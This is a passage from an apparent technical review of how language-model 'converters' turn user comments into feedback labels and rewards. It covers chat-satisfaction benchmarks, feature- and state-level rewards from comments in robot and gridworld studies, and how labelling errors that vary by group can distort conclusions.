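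Accuracy also depends on the form of the question. On Hindi sentences that imply something without stating it, Gemma-4-31B scored 91% when it picked the meaning from a list, but 30% when it had to decide whether a given interpretation followed from the sentence. A converter might therefore do better if its label scheme defines each label. Models might also misread negation, as in "not bad" or "I can't say it's wrong", but none of these benchmarks tests it separately.

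### Two judgements in one message

"Good answer could you please continue from 17 step" clearly means that the user liked the answer and wanted the rest of it. The message is hard to label because only one label can be chosen.

Liu and colleagues' published order of precedence doesn't settle this case, because it ranks only the four kinds of negative feedback, with corrections that include details first and rephrased requests last. They also state in their guidelines that positive and negative labels never overlap, although they describe this message as part positive and part negative. So it's unclear which label the message received.

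Messages that fit several categories made up about 1% of the annotated turns, but clear praise was similarly rare, at about 1% of the follow-ups in WildChat. If mixed messages are a large share of the messages that contain any praise, a rule that labels them as complaints would remove much of the positive data. Labelling each passage separately avoids having to choose between praise and complaint, and the 2024 converter that quoted the words expressing feedback could already do this in principle.

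A comment may also refer to an earlier response. Liu and colleagues attach all feedback to the most recent response, but acknowledge that users sometimes want to revise an older one. If a user writes "the first version was better", this rule correctly records a complaint against the latest response but gives the first version no credit. If the user writes "go back, your second answer had the wrong dates", the rule records the complaint against the latest response, which may not contain the mistake. None of the chat studies described so far measures how often this happens. The next section describes a gridworld study in which the converter could not resolve some references.

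### Labels chosen when in doubt

Every label scheme has an option that the converter defaults to when the right label is unclear. In *Sarc7* it was often "deadpan". In feedback data it is usually "neutral" or "no feedback", and developers sometimes recommend it in the prompt to reduce false alarms. The converter then misses more of the feedback from people who express themselves indirectly.

In *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue*, Wang, Zhu and Ning (2026) show how strong this tendency is in 16 current models. The models had to label each message as normal dialogue, an explicit revision or an implicit conflict, which is a follow-up that clashes with an earlier request without saying so. In their example, a user plans a trip with a wife and children, then asks for a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show.

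On average, the models found only 25% of the implicit conflicts. Kimi K2.6 found the most (53%), Claude Opus 4.8 found 40%, and GPT-5.5 found 12%. The models often labelled the conflicts they missed as normal dialogue. The test is small. The percentages suggest a set of about 60 conflicts, so a single message would change a score by nearly two points.

When GPT-5.5 answered the user without being told to look for conflicts, another model graded 30% of its replies as recognising the conflict. GPT-5.5 seems to detect more conflicts than it labels. If that holds for feedback too, a converter's labels may leave out some of what the model detects in a message, and prompting it to describe the message first might recover some of that information.

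These messages aren't complaints, but a converter must also compare a message with what came before to recognise a rephrased request. The models also seem to fail because they misread the text, not because the text lacks the information. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, found only 8% of the conflicts at first. After Wang, Zhu and Ning trained it on about 2,500 synthetic examples, it outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 on their benchmark, which it couldn't have done if the text held no evidence of the conflicts.

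### Dissatisfaction that users didn't write down

Researchers can only find out how much the text leaves out by asking users, as Saito and colleagues did. Of the 824 messages in their test, 147 (17.8%) came right after a response the user had marked as dissatisfying.

The label describes the marked response but is applied to the user's next message. That message counts as dissatisfied even if the user had moved on to something else. Messages after unmarked responses count as not dissatisfied, which doesn't mean the user was satisfied.

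The researchers compared four inputs: the assistant's last response, the user's message, both together, and the user's message with the user's previous one. They only prompted GPT-5.1, but trained BERT-small on 60% of the messages. They also tried anomaly detection, which turns each text into a list of numbers and flags texts whose lists are far from their neighbours. The table gives the average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve) for each input, as a percentage averaged over five random splits of the data. Random guessing would score 17.8%.

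| Method | Response only | Message only | Response and message | Previous message and message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, no examples | 20.3 | 25.9 | 19.9 | 23.7 |
| GPT-5.1, two examples | 18.9 | 26.1 | 20.7 | 26.0 |
| BERT-small, trained | 32.0 | 33.1 | 33.0 | 33.2 |
| Anomaly detection (local outlier factor, OpenAI embeddings) | 26.2 | 20.0 | 27.5 | 32.8 |

GPT-5.1 answered only with a 1 or a 0, and for such yes-or-no answers the usual calculation reduces to

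average precision = recall × precision + (1 − recall) × 17.8%.

So a score of 25.9% doesn't mean that 25.9% of the messages GPT-5.1 flagged were dissatisfied. If it found half of the dissatisfied messages, about 34% of its flags were correct, or about 22% when it also saw the assistant's response. Saito and colleagues don't report its actual recall. In the prompt they published, they told GPT-5.1 to infer dissatisfaction even when the user hadn't expressed it, so the low scores can't be due to it looking only for open complaints.

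BERT-small's higher score doesn't show that it is better at classifying users' reactions. It scored 32.0% from the assistant's response alone, and adding the user's message raised this by only a point. It may have learned which kinds of responses or conversations tend to displease people, especially as its training and test data shared some conversations. Each test set had only about 250 messages, about 44 of them dissatisfied, so differences of a few points mean little.

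Comparing a message with the user's previous one improved anomaly detection from 20.0% to 32.8%. For example, one user asked for an Instagram bio for an Apple Watch shop, then replied only "SHORTER". That word could be an ordinary request, but the abrupt change of style is a clue. The comparison didn't help in Polish, Spanish or Japanese, though these samples had only 20, 6 and 26 conversations.

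One Japanese user replied, "No, that's the one currently airing on terrestrial television", but hadn't marked the response as dissatisfying. A converter using any of the label schemes described so far would probably label this reply a correction, and therefore negative. That label would fit the words but not the user's attitude. Saito and colleagues also found nearly identical messages that followed a response marked as dissatisfying in one conversation and an unmarked response in another.

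Some users write nothing after the response they mark. Before filtering, the English data had 157 conversations, and the researchers dropped 50 of them, nearly a third, because they ended right after the marked response.

### Failures without a complaint

*MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) collected 194 ChatGPT conversations from 25 students, who added notes on what they had wanted and how it had gone. By the students' own accounts, 45 of the conversations failed. The reported rates imply that the student sent no follow-up in about nine of these. The student did continue in the other 36 or so, but the researchers found that most failures were recognisable only with the notes. One student sent 16 follow-ups and rated the conversation 4 out of 5, but noted that about 10% of the answers were inaccurate.

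Conversations with follow-ups failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for single exchanges. This is a problem for schemes that treat further engagement as a good sign, such as Peng and colleagues'. When the user asked for "5 more" uses for a brick, the request didn't show whether they liked the first list, so such a scheme might give a positive label to a list that had disappointed them. Most of the longer conversations still succeeded, and the exact rates won't generalise because the students chose which conversations to submit.

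Even when people comment, what they write can differ from their overall rating. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, used GPT-4.1 to score customer support conversations and compared its scores with the customers' own ratings. The correlation was 0.65 across 385 chats, but in 83 the two scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. Hong and Potteiger suggest that people write about what stood out, while their ratings also reflect what went smoothly and drew no comment.

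The correlation rises to 0.91 without those 83 chats. Removing the worst errors would raise any method's correlation, so the increase isn't evidence that this method works well, as Hong and Potteiger acknowledge. They work for Dimension Labs, whose software produced the scores. Still, they recognised a predictable pattern in 60 of the 83 disagreements, so a better prompt might fix some of them.

Some of the missing information is about the user. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict the scores that 90 Chinese users gave individual responses. The models saw the conversation up to and including the response, but not the user's next message. Without information about the user, their predictions correlated only weakly with the real scores (0.13 to 0.21). Adding a summary of the user's past ratings and preferences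 raised the correlation to 0.36. But reusing the score of the nearest match in the same user's history gave 0.33, so most of the gain may come from knowing whether the user tends to score generously or harshly.

### How much a stronger reader could recover

Better models should make fewer mistakes with pasted logs, hints and obvious sarcasm, because the evidence is in the text. GPT-5.1 is no longer among the strongest models, so newer ones may also score higher on unstated dissatisfaction. But even a more capable model can detect only some of it from the text.

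Suppose that 100 users write "5 more" in otherwise identical conversations, and 30 of them are dissatisfied. A converter that receives only this text must give all 100 the same label. Its lowest possible error rate is 30%, which it reaches by labelling them all "not dissatisfied". More context, such as the user's previous message, past ratings or later behaviour, can lower that rate if it distinguishes the dissatisfied users from the rest.

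A strong reader could at least report the uncertainty by describing each of the 100 messages as "30% likely to be dissatisfied", which would be correct even though no single label is correct for all of them. Most converters discard this information by returning only a category. Asking them for their confidence doesn't necessarily help. Mixtral, for example, almost always gave the maximum confidence.

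### Why agreement with outsiders can mislead

Most tests of converters compare the labels with those of outside readers instead of asking the user. For example, *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) used a DeepSeek model to score users' satisfaction in coding conversations and found that manual reviews agreed with it in over 87% of cases. The reviewers considered the quality of the responses and looked for words of thanks or complaint. Their agreement is good evidence that the model's scores were a sensible reading of the conversations, but the reviewers and the model relied on the same text.

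Suppose 200 of 1,000 users are dissatisfied, but only 80 show it in their messages. Careful annotators mark those 80 as negative, and a converter finds 76 of them. Its recall is 95% against the annotators' labels but 38% against the users' actual dissatisfaction.

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap for social media posts. In the study, 123 people labelled the emotions in 729 of their own posts, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Outside annotators and five language models from 2023 and 2024 then labelled the same posts. The table compares each group's majority vote with the writers' own labels, using F1 averaged over the emotions. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, which is 1 for perfect labels.

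| Readers | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People of a different age, gender or race* | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| People of the same age group, gender and race | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

*They differed from the author in at least two of the three.

The task is much harder than telling praise from complaint, so the numbers don't apply to feedback, though the pattern probably does. Readers did well when authors used words like "happy" or "thank you", and badly when the text had few emotional cues. One author used a smiley when introducing a pet dove called Toki, and reported feeling love, excitement and optimism. Others wrote emotional-sounding posts and labelled them neutral.

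The models also agreed more closely with the authors than the human annotators did. So when a model and an outside annotator disagree, the annotator may be wrong, and measuring a converter against such annotators can also understate its accuracy.

Li and colleagues found that the models generally agreed with one another more than the people did, even though the models often missed what the writers had felt. Keeping only the labels on which two converters agree is therefore of limited use. It should remove some misreadings, but when the user's opinion isn't in the text, two converters can easily agree on the wrong label.

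## Turning comments into rewards for features and states

A polarity label covers a whole response, but many comments concern only one part of it. For example, someone who tells a delivery robot "you were quick, but you nearly hit that man" is praising its speed and criticizing the near miss. A converter can keep both judgments by returning a value for each feature the person mentions, such as speed, or for each state the agent was in. The extra detail also makes attribution errors more likely, because the converter has more features or states to choose from when it assigns each judgment.

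Most research on turning comments into rewards for features and states uses games and simulated robots. These settings are much simpler than chat, but the researchers know the true reward and can check the labels against it.

### From sentiment to reward weights

*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2021) set out the approach that later work builds on. It adapts aspect-based sentiment analysis, which identifies what a reviewer liked about a restaurant or product. The method splits a comment into the features it mentions and the sentiment towards them, then uses regression to find the feature values that best explain the sentiments.

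The comments came from a two-player game. One player, the learner, steered a robot that had eight seconds to collect coloured shapes from one of four corners. Each shape was worth between -10 and 10 points, but only the other player, the teacher, could see the values. The teacher sent messages after each round. In total, 104 pairs played ten rounds each.

The model assumes that the reward for an action is a weighted sum of the features present:

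R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Kφ_K.

Here φ₁ is 1 if the first feature (say, a blue square) is present and 0 if it isn't, and w₁ is how much the teacher values it. The robot has to infer the weights. It treats the sentiment of each comment, ζ, as a noisy measurement of them:

ζ = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_Kw_K + noise.

The numbers f₁ to f_K add up to 1 and give the share of the comment that is about each feature. Finding them is the hard part, and the method depends on the form of the comment. Some rounds contained more than one form of comment.

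| Form | Example | What the sentiment applies to | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | "Keep it up excellent" | Everything the robot just collected | 63% |
| Descriptive | "I think Yellow is bad" | The features named | 34% |
| Imperative | "Top left would have been better" | The objects in that corner | 6% |

Instead of a language model, this early converter used a small classifier to identify the form, word lists to pick out the colours, shapes and corners, and a standard sentiment tool to supply a score. The researchers rescaled the score to run from -30 to 30.

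Every weight starts at zero with a variance of 25, and the noise has a variance of 0.5. If n comments each concern a single feature and nothing else, the estimate for that feature is

w = 2 × (sum of the sentiments) / (2n + 0.04),

which is almost exactly the average sentiment. For example, "The light-blue squares are high valued" had a sentiment of +13. That comment alone would give blue squares a weight of 12.7.

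General praise is harder to use. Suppose the robot collects three pink squares and one blue circle, and the teacher writes "Good job", with a sentiment of +16. The robot then attributes 75% of the comment to pink squares and 25% to blue circles, and the same update gives them weights of 18.6 and 6.2. But the teacher may dislike blue circles and have praised the round despite them. The robot can learn this only from later comments about blue circles or about rounds with a different mix of objects.

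### The literal and pragmatic versions

The literal version of the model uses only the sentiment the tool detects. It learns little from a message such as "pink circles", which is clearly a recommendation but contains no word of praise.

The pragmatic version adds two assumptions about how people talk, based on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation. One is that a teacher who mentions something without judging it probably means it as a recommendation, so the model changes a neutral sentiment to +15. The other is that teachers mention what matters, so after each update the model makes a second one that lowers the weights of all the features the teacher didn't mention.

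Sumers and colleagues then paired new teachers with the artificial learners. Averaged over ten rounds, the literal version earned 34.7% of the highest possible score and the pragmatic version earned 42.8%. Human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their scores, had earned 44.3%. A neural network trained to predict the weights directly from the messages and the robot's behaviour earned 35.0%. It mishandled descriptive complaints such as "yellow is bad", which were rare in its training data.

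These scores don't show how much each assumption helped. In a separate test that used one form of comment at a time, the two assumptions together raised the score most for descriptive comments, from 40.6% to 58.2%.

Lowering the value of unmentioned features works in this game because the robot can visit only one corner and loses little by ignoring an object nobody has recommended. The same rule would be risky for a chat assistant, because users rarely thank an assistant for not deleting their files, and every comment about something else would make leaving the files alone seem less valuable.

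### What a speaker implies by not mentioning a feature

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) makes a milder assumption, treating an unmentioned feature as irrelevant to the choice rather than undesirable. (This is a different team from the one behind *WildReward*.)

In their main task, a person chooses between two mushrooms and describes the features that mattered. The method creates more training pairs by swapping the unmentioned features between the two mushrooms and keeping the preference. If someone prefers a zesty, light mushroom to a mild, heavy one because it is zesty, the method adds a pair in which a zesty, heavy mushroom beats a mild, light one. Each mushroom has six features, so an answer that mentions only one can yield up to 31 extra pairs, one for each combination of swaps among the other five.

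The researchers also asked people to compare individual features, such as the two mushrooms' colours. They trained on both kinds of answer with

loss = (1 − β) × loss on whole mushrooms + β × loss on single features,

where both losses use the Bradley-Terry model and β is 0.5. In simulations, the full method learned an accurate reward from fewer comparisons than ordinary preference data needed. The advantage was greatest when only one of the six features mattered.

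A second task used real people's descriptions of flights, such as "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". GPT-4 converted each description into a list showing which of eight features mattered. The method again beat comparisons alone, but this result measures the learned reward, not GPT-4's accuracy. In a study with 36 people, 12 in each group, those who compared mushrooms and also wrote descriptions reported no more frustration than those who only compared them. Groups this small could have revealed only large differences.

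The assumption fails when people mention only the most striking difference. Suppose someone prefers a fast, careful robot to a slow, careless one and explains, "it was faster". The method then swaps how careful the robots are and adds a pair in which a fast, careless robot beats a slow, careful one. Together, the two pairs pull the weight of carefulness towards zero, even if the person cares about it a lot. The swap would do no harm if both robots had been equally careful, because the method only exchanges values from the original pair.

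The same thing happens if the person did mention carefulness but the converter missed it. The missed comment then counts as evidence that the feature doesn't matter, whereas in most of the schemes described so far it would only be lost.

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, show how to make such mistakes less costly. Their robot arm carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person, and learns from demonstrations paired with instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop". GPT-4o marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant to each instruction. The obvious next step is to delete the rest. Hwang and colleagues instead penalise the reward model when its output depends on an unmarked number:

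penalty = λ × the sum of |reward after randomly changing number j − original reward|,

where the sum runs over the unmarked numbers and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Deletion worked well when the marks were perfect but poorly with GPT-4o's marks. The penalty worked with both, probably because the demonstrations can outweigh a wrong mark, whereas nothing can restore a deleted number.

GPT-4o was more accurate when the instructions were clear. With clear instructions, it marked every relevant number, and 79% of its marks were correct. With vague ones, such as "Stay away" or "Table", it marked 91% of the relevant numbers, but only 53% of its marks were correct.

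Hwang and colleagues then had GPT-5 clarify the vague instructions by comparing each demonstration with the shortest route. GPT-5 recovered the intended instruction 76.4% of the time. The clarified instructions raised GPT-4o's precision from 53% to 71%, but its recall was 88%, no better than before. Clarification removed many unnecessary marks but didn't help GPT-4o find the features it had missed. Missing a feature is the more dangerous error if a method treats unmarked features as irrelevant.

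### How accurately models pick out features

*PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) checked this step more directly. Participants watched pairs of videos of a robot moving among people, chose the video they preferred from each pair, and could add an explanation. GPT-4 received the explanation and a list of three features: distance to the goal, distance to people, and speed. For each relevant feature, it returned a sentiment (positive or negative) and a magnitude (high or low). For instance, "moved at a slower pace" should become "speed, positive, low", meaning that the person liked the low speed.

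A program then searched the preferred video for the part that best matched each label, such as the slowest few moments, and training raised or lowered the reward for that part. GPT-4 agreed with a human labeller on the feature 85.7% of the time, on the sentiment 77.1% and on the magnitude 80%. These percentages match 30, 27 and 28 out of 35, so the sample was probably small, and the true rates could easily differ by ten points.

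Some of the mistakes would have done little harm. In one published example, GPT-4 labelled "moved at a slower pace" as "speed, negative, high". This misdescribes the video, which the person was praising for being slow. But the label lowers the reward for the fastest moments, so the robot still learns that slower is better. Errors in sentiment and magnitude cancel out when they occur together, but either one alone reverses the preference.

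Holk and colleagues were more worried about features that the person hadn't mentioned, which GPT-4 added 11.5% of the time. They noticed that many of its errors fitted the prompt's general description of the robot's task. GPT-4 may have filled gaps in the comments with assumptions about what a good robot would do. It made the most mistakes with speed, perhaps because a fast robot reaches its goal sooner but seems less safe.

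Even so, the robot trained with these labels earned a reward of just over 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for one trained on the same number of preferences without explanations.

*A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Aperstein and Apartsin, 2026) tested a related skill on student feedback. A language model judged how well a comment's text supported a given label, such as a complaint about the workload. Its judgments agreed moderately with human labels (kappa 0.56). This task is probably easier than picking out features from scratch, because the model is given the label to check.

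They needed this check because their own course reviews were synthetic. A program picked one to three of 20 aspects at random and a sentiment for each, and a language model wrote a review to match these labels, but the reviews didn't always express them. A model trained to find the aspects in these reviews reached an F1 of only 0.276, while one trained on real student comments with human labels reached 0.767 on comments of that kind. The task was easier with the real comments because they involved fewer aspects. But scores rose when the researchers kept only the synthetic reviews that matched their labels, so faulty labels explain part of the gap.

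### Labelling places on a map

*From Words To Rewards* (Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2026) converts comments into values for states instead of features. In the main experiment, the states are squares on a 5-by-10 grid that represents a house. An agent takes ten steps, each up or to the right, and should follow a target path that only the human can see. The human also sees the agent's path and landmarks such as a chair or a clock. The agent reads the human's comment and tries again, four times in each run.

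The converter, GPT-4o, receives the comment, the squares the agent visited, and the names and positions of the landmarks. The prompt instructs it to first classify the comment as a description of the goal, an instruction or an evaluation, since "to the left of the lamp is good" could be praise for a step the agent took or a suggestion to take one. GPT-4o then identifies the squares the comment refers to and labels each one 1 (good) or 0 (bad). The prompt includes worked examples, and the software restricts the answer to a fixed format. Squares have chess-style names such as b3 because older models often misread coordinates like (2, 3).

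From these labels, the agent estimates the value of each square as

value = (0.5 + number of 1s) / (1 + number of labels).

A square with no labels has a value of 0.5. A single label moves it to 0.75 or 0.25. The agent then finds the path with the highest total value, so it can try squares it has never visited if someone has recommended them.

The 26 participants were mostly university students. Some wrote whatever they liked. Others first read five short instructions, which told them to name particular places or steps and explain which were good or bad, and not to compare attempts, refer to the grey path or give directions such as "turn right". For comparison, participants also chose the better of two paths or gave overall verdicts such as "terrible", which a sentiment tool applied to every square on the path.

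With the instructions, 70.6% of the labels were correct, compared with 63.7% of the labels from choices between paths. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues report that the instructions raised accuracy by 19.1%. They don't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative increase, so accuracy without the instructions was either 51.5% or about 59%.

A label counts as correct if it agrees with the target path, so these figures reflect participants' mistakes as well as GPT-4o's. If a participant recommended the wrong square and GPT-4o interpreted the comment correctly, the label would still count as wrong.

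After four comments, 13 of the 51 runs with instructions (25.5%) produced an agent that followed the target path perfectly. None of the 45 runs without instructions did, nor did any run based on overall verdicts or choices between paths. Telling the agent the true value of every square it visited produced a perfect path in 25% of simulated runs.

The average number of wrong steps, a less strict measure than perfection, shows a similar pattern. Comments written with the instructions led to significantly fewer wrong steps than choices between paths, while comments written without them led to about as many as the choices did. Comments averaged about 17 words in both groups, so the improvement came from what people wrote about.

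### Newer models and clearer speakers

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also gave the same comments to other models. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended with a perfect path.

| Converter | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.8 | 2.2 |
| Sonar | 15.7 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 25.2 | 8.8 |
| GPT-4o | 25.5 | 0.0 |
| o3-mini | 25.5 | 0.0 |
| o1 | 27.5 | 4.4 |
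| Sonar-reasoning | 31.4 | 4.4 |

One run changes the score by about two points, so differences of a few points mean little here. The average number of wrong steps is more informative. It was 23% lower with GPT-4.5 than with GPT-4o, and 30% lower with Perplexity's Sonar-reasoning.

The instructions made as much difference as the choice of model. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest converter, ended with 4.7 wrong steps when people had read the instructions, while Sonar-reasoning, the strongest, ended with 4.5 when they hadn't. When people had read the instructions, Sonar-reasoning ended with 2.3.

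The comparison is rough because people commented on paths that the agent chose using GPT-4o's labels. With another converter, the agent would often have taken a different path, and the next comment might not have fitted it. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the strongest current models might do better.

### Comments that the converter couldn't ground

To ground a comment, a converter has to connect the words to something in its input. One participant wrote, "follow the gray path until you reach the star". Anyone looking at the participant's screen would understand this instruction, but GPT-4o's prompt didn't include the locations of the path or the star. Adding them would have revealed what the agent was supposed to learn from the comments.

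Other comments failed because of problems that a developer could fix. One participant complained that the latest path was worse than the initial one and told the agent, "Retract to your first attempt", but the prompt didn't include earlier paths. Including them would make this comment usable, and including earlier responses would do the same for chat messages such as "the first version was better". Another comment, "Go up more on the right", describes a movement, but the label scheme only has values for squares. Adding values for actions could make it possible to record this comment.

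A more capable model might at least detect that a location is missing and return no label. If it guesses instead, the reward model treats the guess as human feedback. The instructions to participants reduced the problem by ruling out comments that the converter couldn't ground. That is practical for paid annotators, but ordinary users of a chat assistant won't read rules before giving feedback.

Even with instructions, people described the same rooms quite differently. When two participants commented on the same rooms, only 22% of all the labels GPT-4o drew from their comments were common to both, up from 10% without instructions. Some of this variation is harmless, since one person may praise the start of a path while another criticises the end.

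### Why imperfect labels were good enough

An agent could learn a perfect path with almost 30% of its labels wrong partly because it chooses between whole paths. A few mislabeled squares often don't change which path has the highest total.

If a right path and a wrong one differ in five squares each, the labels on those ten squares determine which path gets the higher total. The right path wins if at least six labels are correct, which happens 85% of the time when each label has a 70% chance of being correct. The paths tie 10% of the time, and the wrong path wins 5% of the time. The real agent had many more paths to choose from, which helps explain why about three-quarters of the runs with instructions didn't end with a perfect path.

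This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If the converter always confused "above the clock" with "below the clock", it could mislabel several neighbouring squares in the same way and make a wrong path look best.

Comments can also contain information that the true reward doesn't. A participant who writes "go above the clock" recommends a square the agent may never have visited, whereas the true rewards in this experiment covered only the squares on the agent's last path. After one round, the agent that learned from instructed comments took 42% fewer wrong steps than at the start and was ahead of the agent that received true rewards. By the fourth round, the agent that received true rewards had a small lead that wasn't statistically significant.

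This advantage was extreme in a test where agents had to form an orange X on the front face of a simulated Rubik's Cube. An agent trained on the true reward got stuck with three of the five necessary squares, while one trained on ten comments succeeded. However, one of the researchers wrote the comments, and all ten stated the goal outright, for example "The goal is to have an orange X". The result is good evidence that words can convey a goal efficiently, but it doesn't show how well GPT-4o would convert comments from someone who only reacts to what the agent does.

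### When comments end up under the wrong feature

Errors that move comments from one feature to another can do much more damage than random errors. Suppose 90 people comment on how a delivery robot drives. Eighty praise its speed and ten complain about its safety, so the correct labels are 80 of +1 on speed and 10 of -1 on safety. A -1 on safety means that the person finds the driving unsafe, not that they dislike safety. Because each comment concerns one feature, the regression used by Sumers and colleagues would give almost the same values as averaging the labels for each feature.

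| Converter | Wrong labels | Average for speed | Average for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 0 of 90 | +1 | -1 |
| Flips 20% of the signs | 18 of 90 | +0.6 | -0.6 |
| Files 16 speed comments under safety | 16 of 90 | +1 | +0.23 |

If the converter flips 20% of the signs for each feature, speed has 64 labels of +1 and 16 of -1, which average +0.6. Safety has eight labels of -1 and two of +1, which average -0.6. Both averages shrink to 60% of their original size but keep their signs. In general, flipping a share p of the labels multiplies an average by 1 − 2p, so the sign stays the same as long as the converter is right more than half the time. Chance matters more with only ten safety comments, but if each label has a 20% chance of flipping, the probability that most of them flip is only 0.6%.

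Now suppose the converter gets every sign right but labels 16 of the speed comments as safety comments. Safety then has 16 labels of +1 and ten of -1, so its average is 6 / 26, or about +0.23. That average is positive even though every comment about safety was a complaint, so training would reward the robot for the driving those comments criticised. The average for speed is still +1, so it doesn't reveal the error. This converter is also slightly more accurate, with 82% of its labels correct compared with 80% for the one that flipped signs.

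The reversal happens because one feature gets so many more comments than the other. Misfiling more than ten of the 80 speed comments (12.5%) as safety comments makes the safety average positive. With 800 speed comments and still only ten about safety, misfiling just over 1.25% would do it. Collecting more comments in the same proportions wouldn't help, because the average would still converge on the wrong value. Praise is rare in chat logs, so a small error rate on the many other messages could distort its labels in the same way.

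Error rates of this size are realistic. In Holk and colleagues' check, GPT-4 added unmentioned features 11.5% of the time. At that rate, the 80 speed comments would produce about nine false labels. If all nine were praise for safety, they would nearly cancel the ten real complaints, giving safety an average of about -0.05. This is a worst case, because some additions would concern other features or be negative.

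A converter can also hide the complaints by scoring unmentioned features as neutral. For *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) had students label the opinions in German restaurant reviews by category, such as food, service and price. Two students misunderstood the guidelines and marked every unmentioned category as neutral instead of leaving it blank. A language model could make the same mistake if its prompt asked for a score on every feature. In the robot example, each speed comment would then add a 0 for safety, and the average safety score would rise from -1 to -10 / 90, about -0.11. The sign would still be correct, but safety would seem hardly to matter.

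Comments may also go under the wrong feature because the right one isn't in the label scheme. If the scheme contains only speed and distance to the goal, the converter has to drop the complaint "you drove over the flower bed" or file it under one of those two. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to add missing features, though it learns from demonstrations, not comments. The robot begins with one feature, distance to the goal, and plans its best route. GPT-4o compares that route with a person's, names a feature that would explain the difference, such as distance from a stove, and writes code to measure it. The robot then refits its feature weights and plans again, and the cycle repeats until its route is close enough to the person's.

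In the simulations, "close enough" depended on the true features, which a developer wouldn't know in practice. The researchers suggest that a person could judge the robot's behaviour instead. For comments, a simple first step would be to add an "other" category and have a person read the comments the converter puts there, so that complaints about missing features don't count towards features already in the scheme.

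## Errors that vary with the speaker, the topic or the model

The delivery robot in the last example would learn the wrong lesson because the converter's errors depended on which feature people were discussing. Errors can also depend on the speaker, the topic or the model doing the labelling. Most of the evidence comes from the social sciences, where researchers use language models to label thousands of texts and then test whether the labels differ between groups. Running the same test on human labels shows whether the model's errors changed the conclusion.

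### When accurate labels give the wrong answer

Suppose a developer counts complaints to find out which of two groups of users is less satisfied. Each group sends 1,000 messages, of which 200 are complaints. The converter never mistakes another message for a complaint, but it recognises 90% of group A's complaints and only 60% of group B's, perhaps because people in group B complain less directly. It therefore records 180 complaints from A and 120 from B. Although 95% of its labels are correct, group B seems to complain a third less than group A, when the two groups are equally satisfied. Collecting more messages would make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion that group A is less satisfied.

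Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, give the condition for avoiding this. If e is the converter's label minus the correct label, and X stands for the variables in the comparison, then

E[e | X] = 0,

which means that the errors must average zero at every value of X. In the example, X is the user's group. Counting a complaint as 1 and anything else as 0, the average error is -0.02 for group A and -0.08 for group B.

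Errors that average zero overall can still distort a comparison between groups. If the converter recorded 220 complaints from A and 180 from B, the total of 400 would be right, but the difference between the groups would be wrong. If the average error is the same in both groups, the difference between them is correct even though each group's rate is wrong. That is why adding a point to every score barely changed the slope in the simulation by Fang and colleagues.

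Randomly flipping a minority of yes-or-no labels also breaks the condition, but it shrinks differences without reversing them, as with the delivery robot. By contrast, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) points out that errors related to the variables in the comparison can raise or lower an estimate and even reverse its sign.

Yang and Wang demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated patient records. To estimate how much a new drug raises the risk of a bad reaction, they had three simulated annotators label which records mentioned one.

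| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect (true effect 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions to the new drug and 1% of the others | 94% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions to the new drug and 30% of the others | 94% | 1.43 |

The effects are in log-odds. The drug actually multiplies the odds of a reaction by 2.7, but the last two annotators' labels would give 1.4 and 4.2. Random errors also distorted the estimate, almost as much as the third annotator's errors did. But a researcher who knows that errors are random also knows that the real effect is larger than the estimate. The last two annotators are equally accurate, and a researcher can't tell from their accuracy that one makes the drug look too safe and the other too dangerous.

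### Errors that followed the interviewee

In an early study, *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) found this kind of error in real data. They used 2,407 interviews in which Rohingya refugees and local Bangladeshis talked about their hopes for their eldest child. Sociologists had labelled 789 of these. The researchers gave ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) and two versions of Llama 2 a definition of each label and four worked examples.

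ChatGPT's labels were 91% accurate, but high accuracy was easy to reach because many of the labels applied to few answers. ChatGPT used most labels too often, and overused some much more than others. The sociologists found secular aspirations 1.2 times as often as religious ones, while ChatGPT found them three times as often.

Ashwin and colleagues found that, for many of the 19 labels, the models' errors were related to the interviewees' characteristics, such as refugee status, sex and education. According to the sociologists' labels, refugees were more likely than locals to have low educational ambitions for their child. ChatGPT's labels suggested the opposite, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. They also suggested that parents had lower ambitions for sons than for daughters. That difference was statistically significant, but the sociologists' labels didn't support it.

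Small models trained on the sociologists' labels failed the same test for only one of the 19 labels, about as many as expected by chance. These models had the advantage of learning the sociologists' conventions from hundreds of interviews. The language models in the study are now very old and were given machine translations of the interviews, so the study is better evidence that such errors can occur than of how often current models make them.

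### How often the conclusion changes

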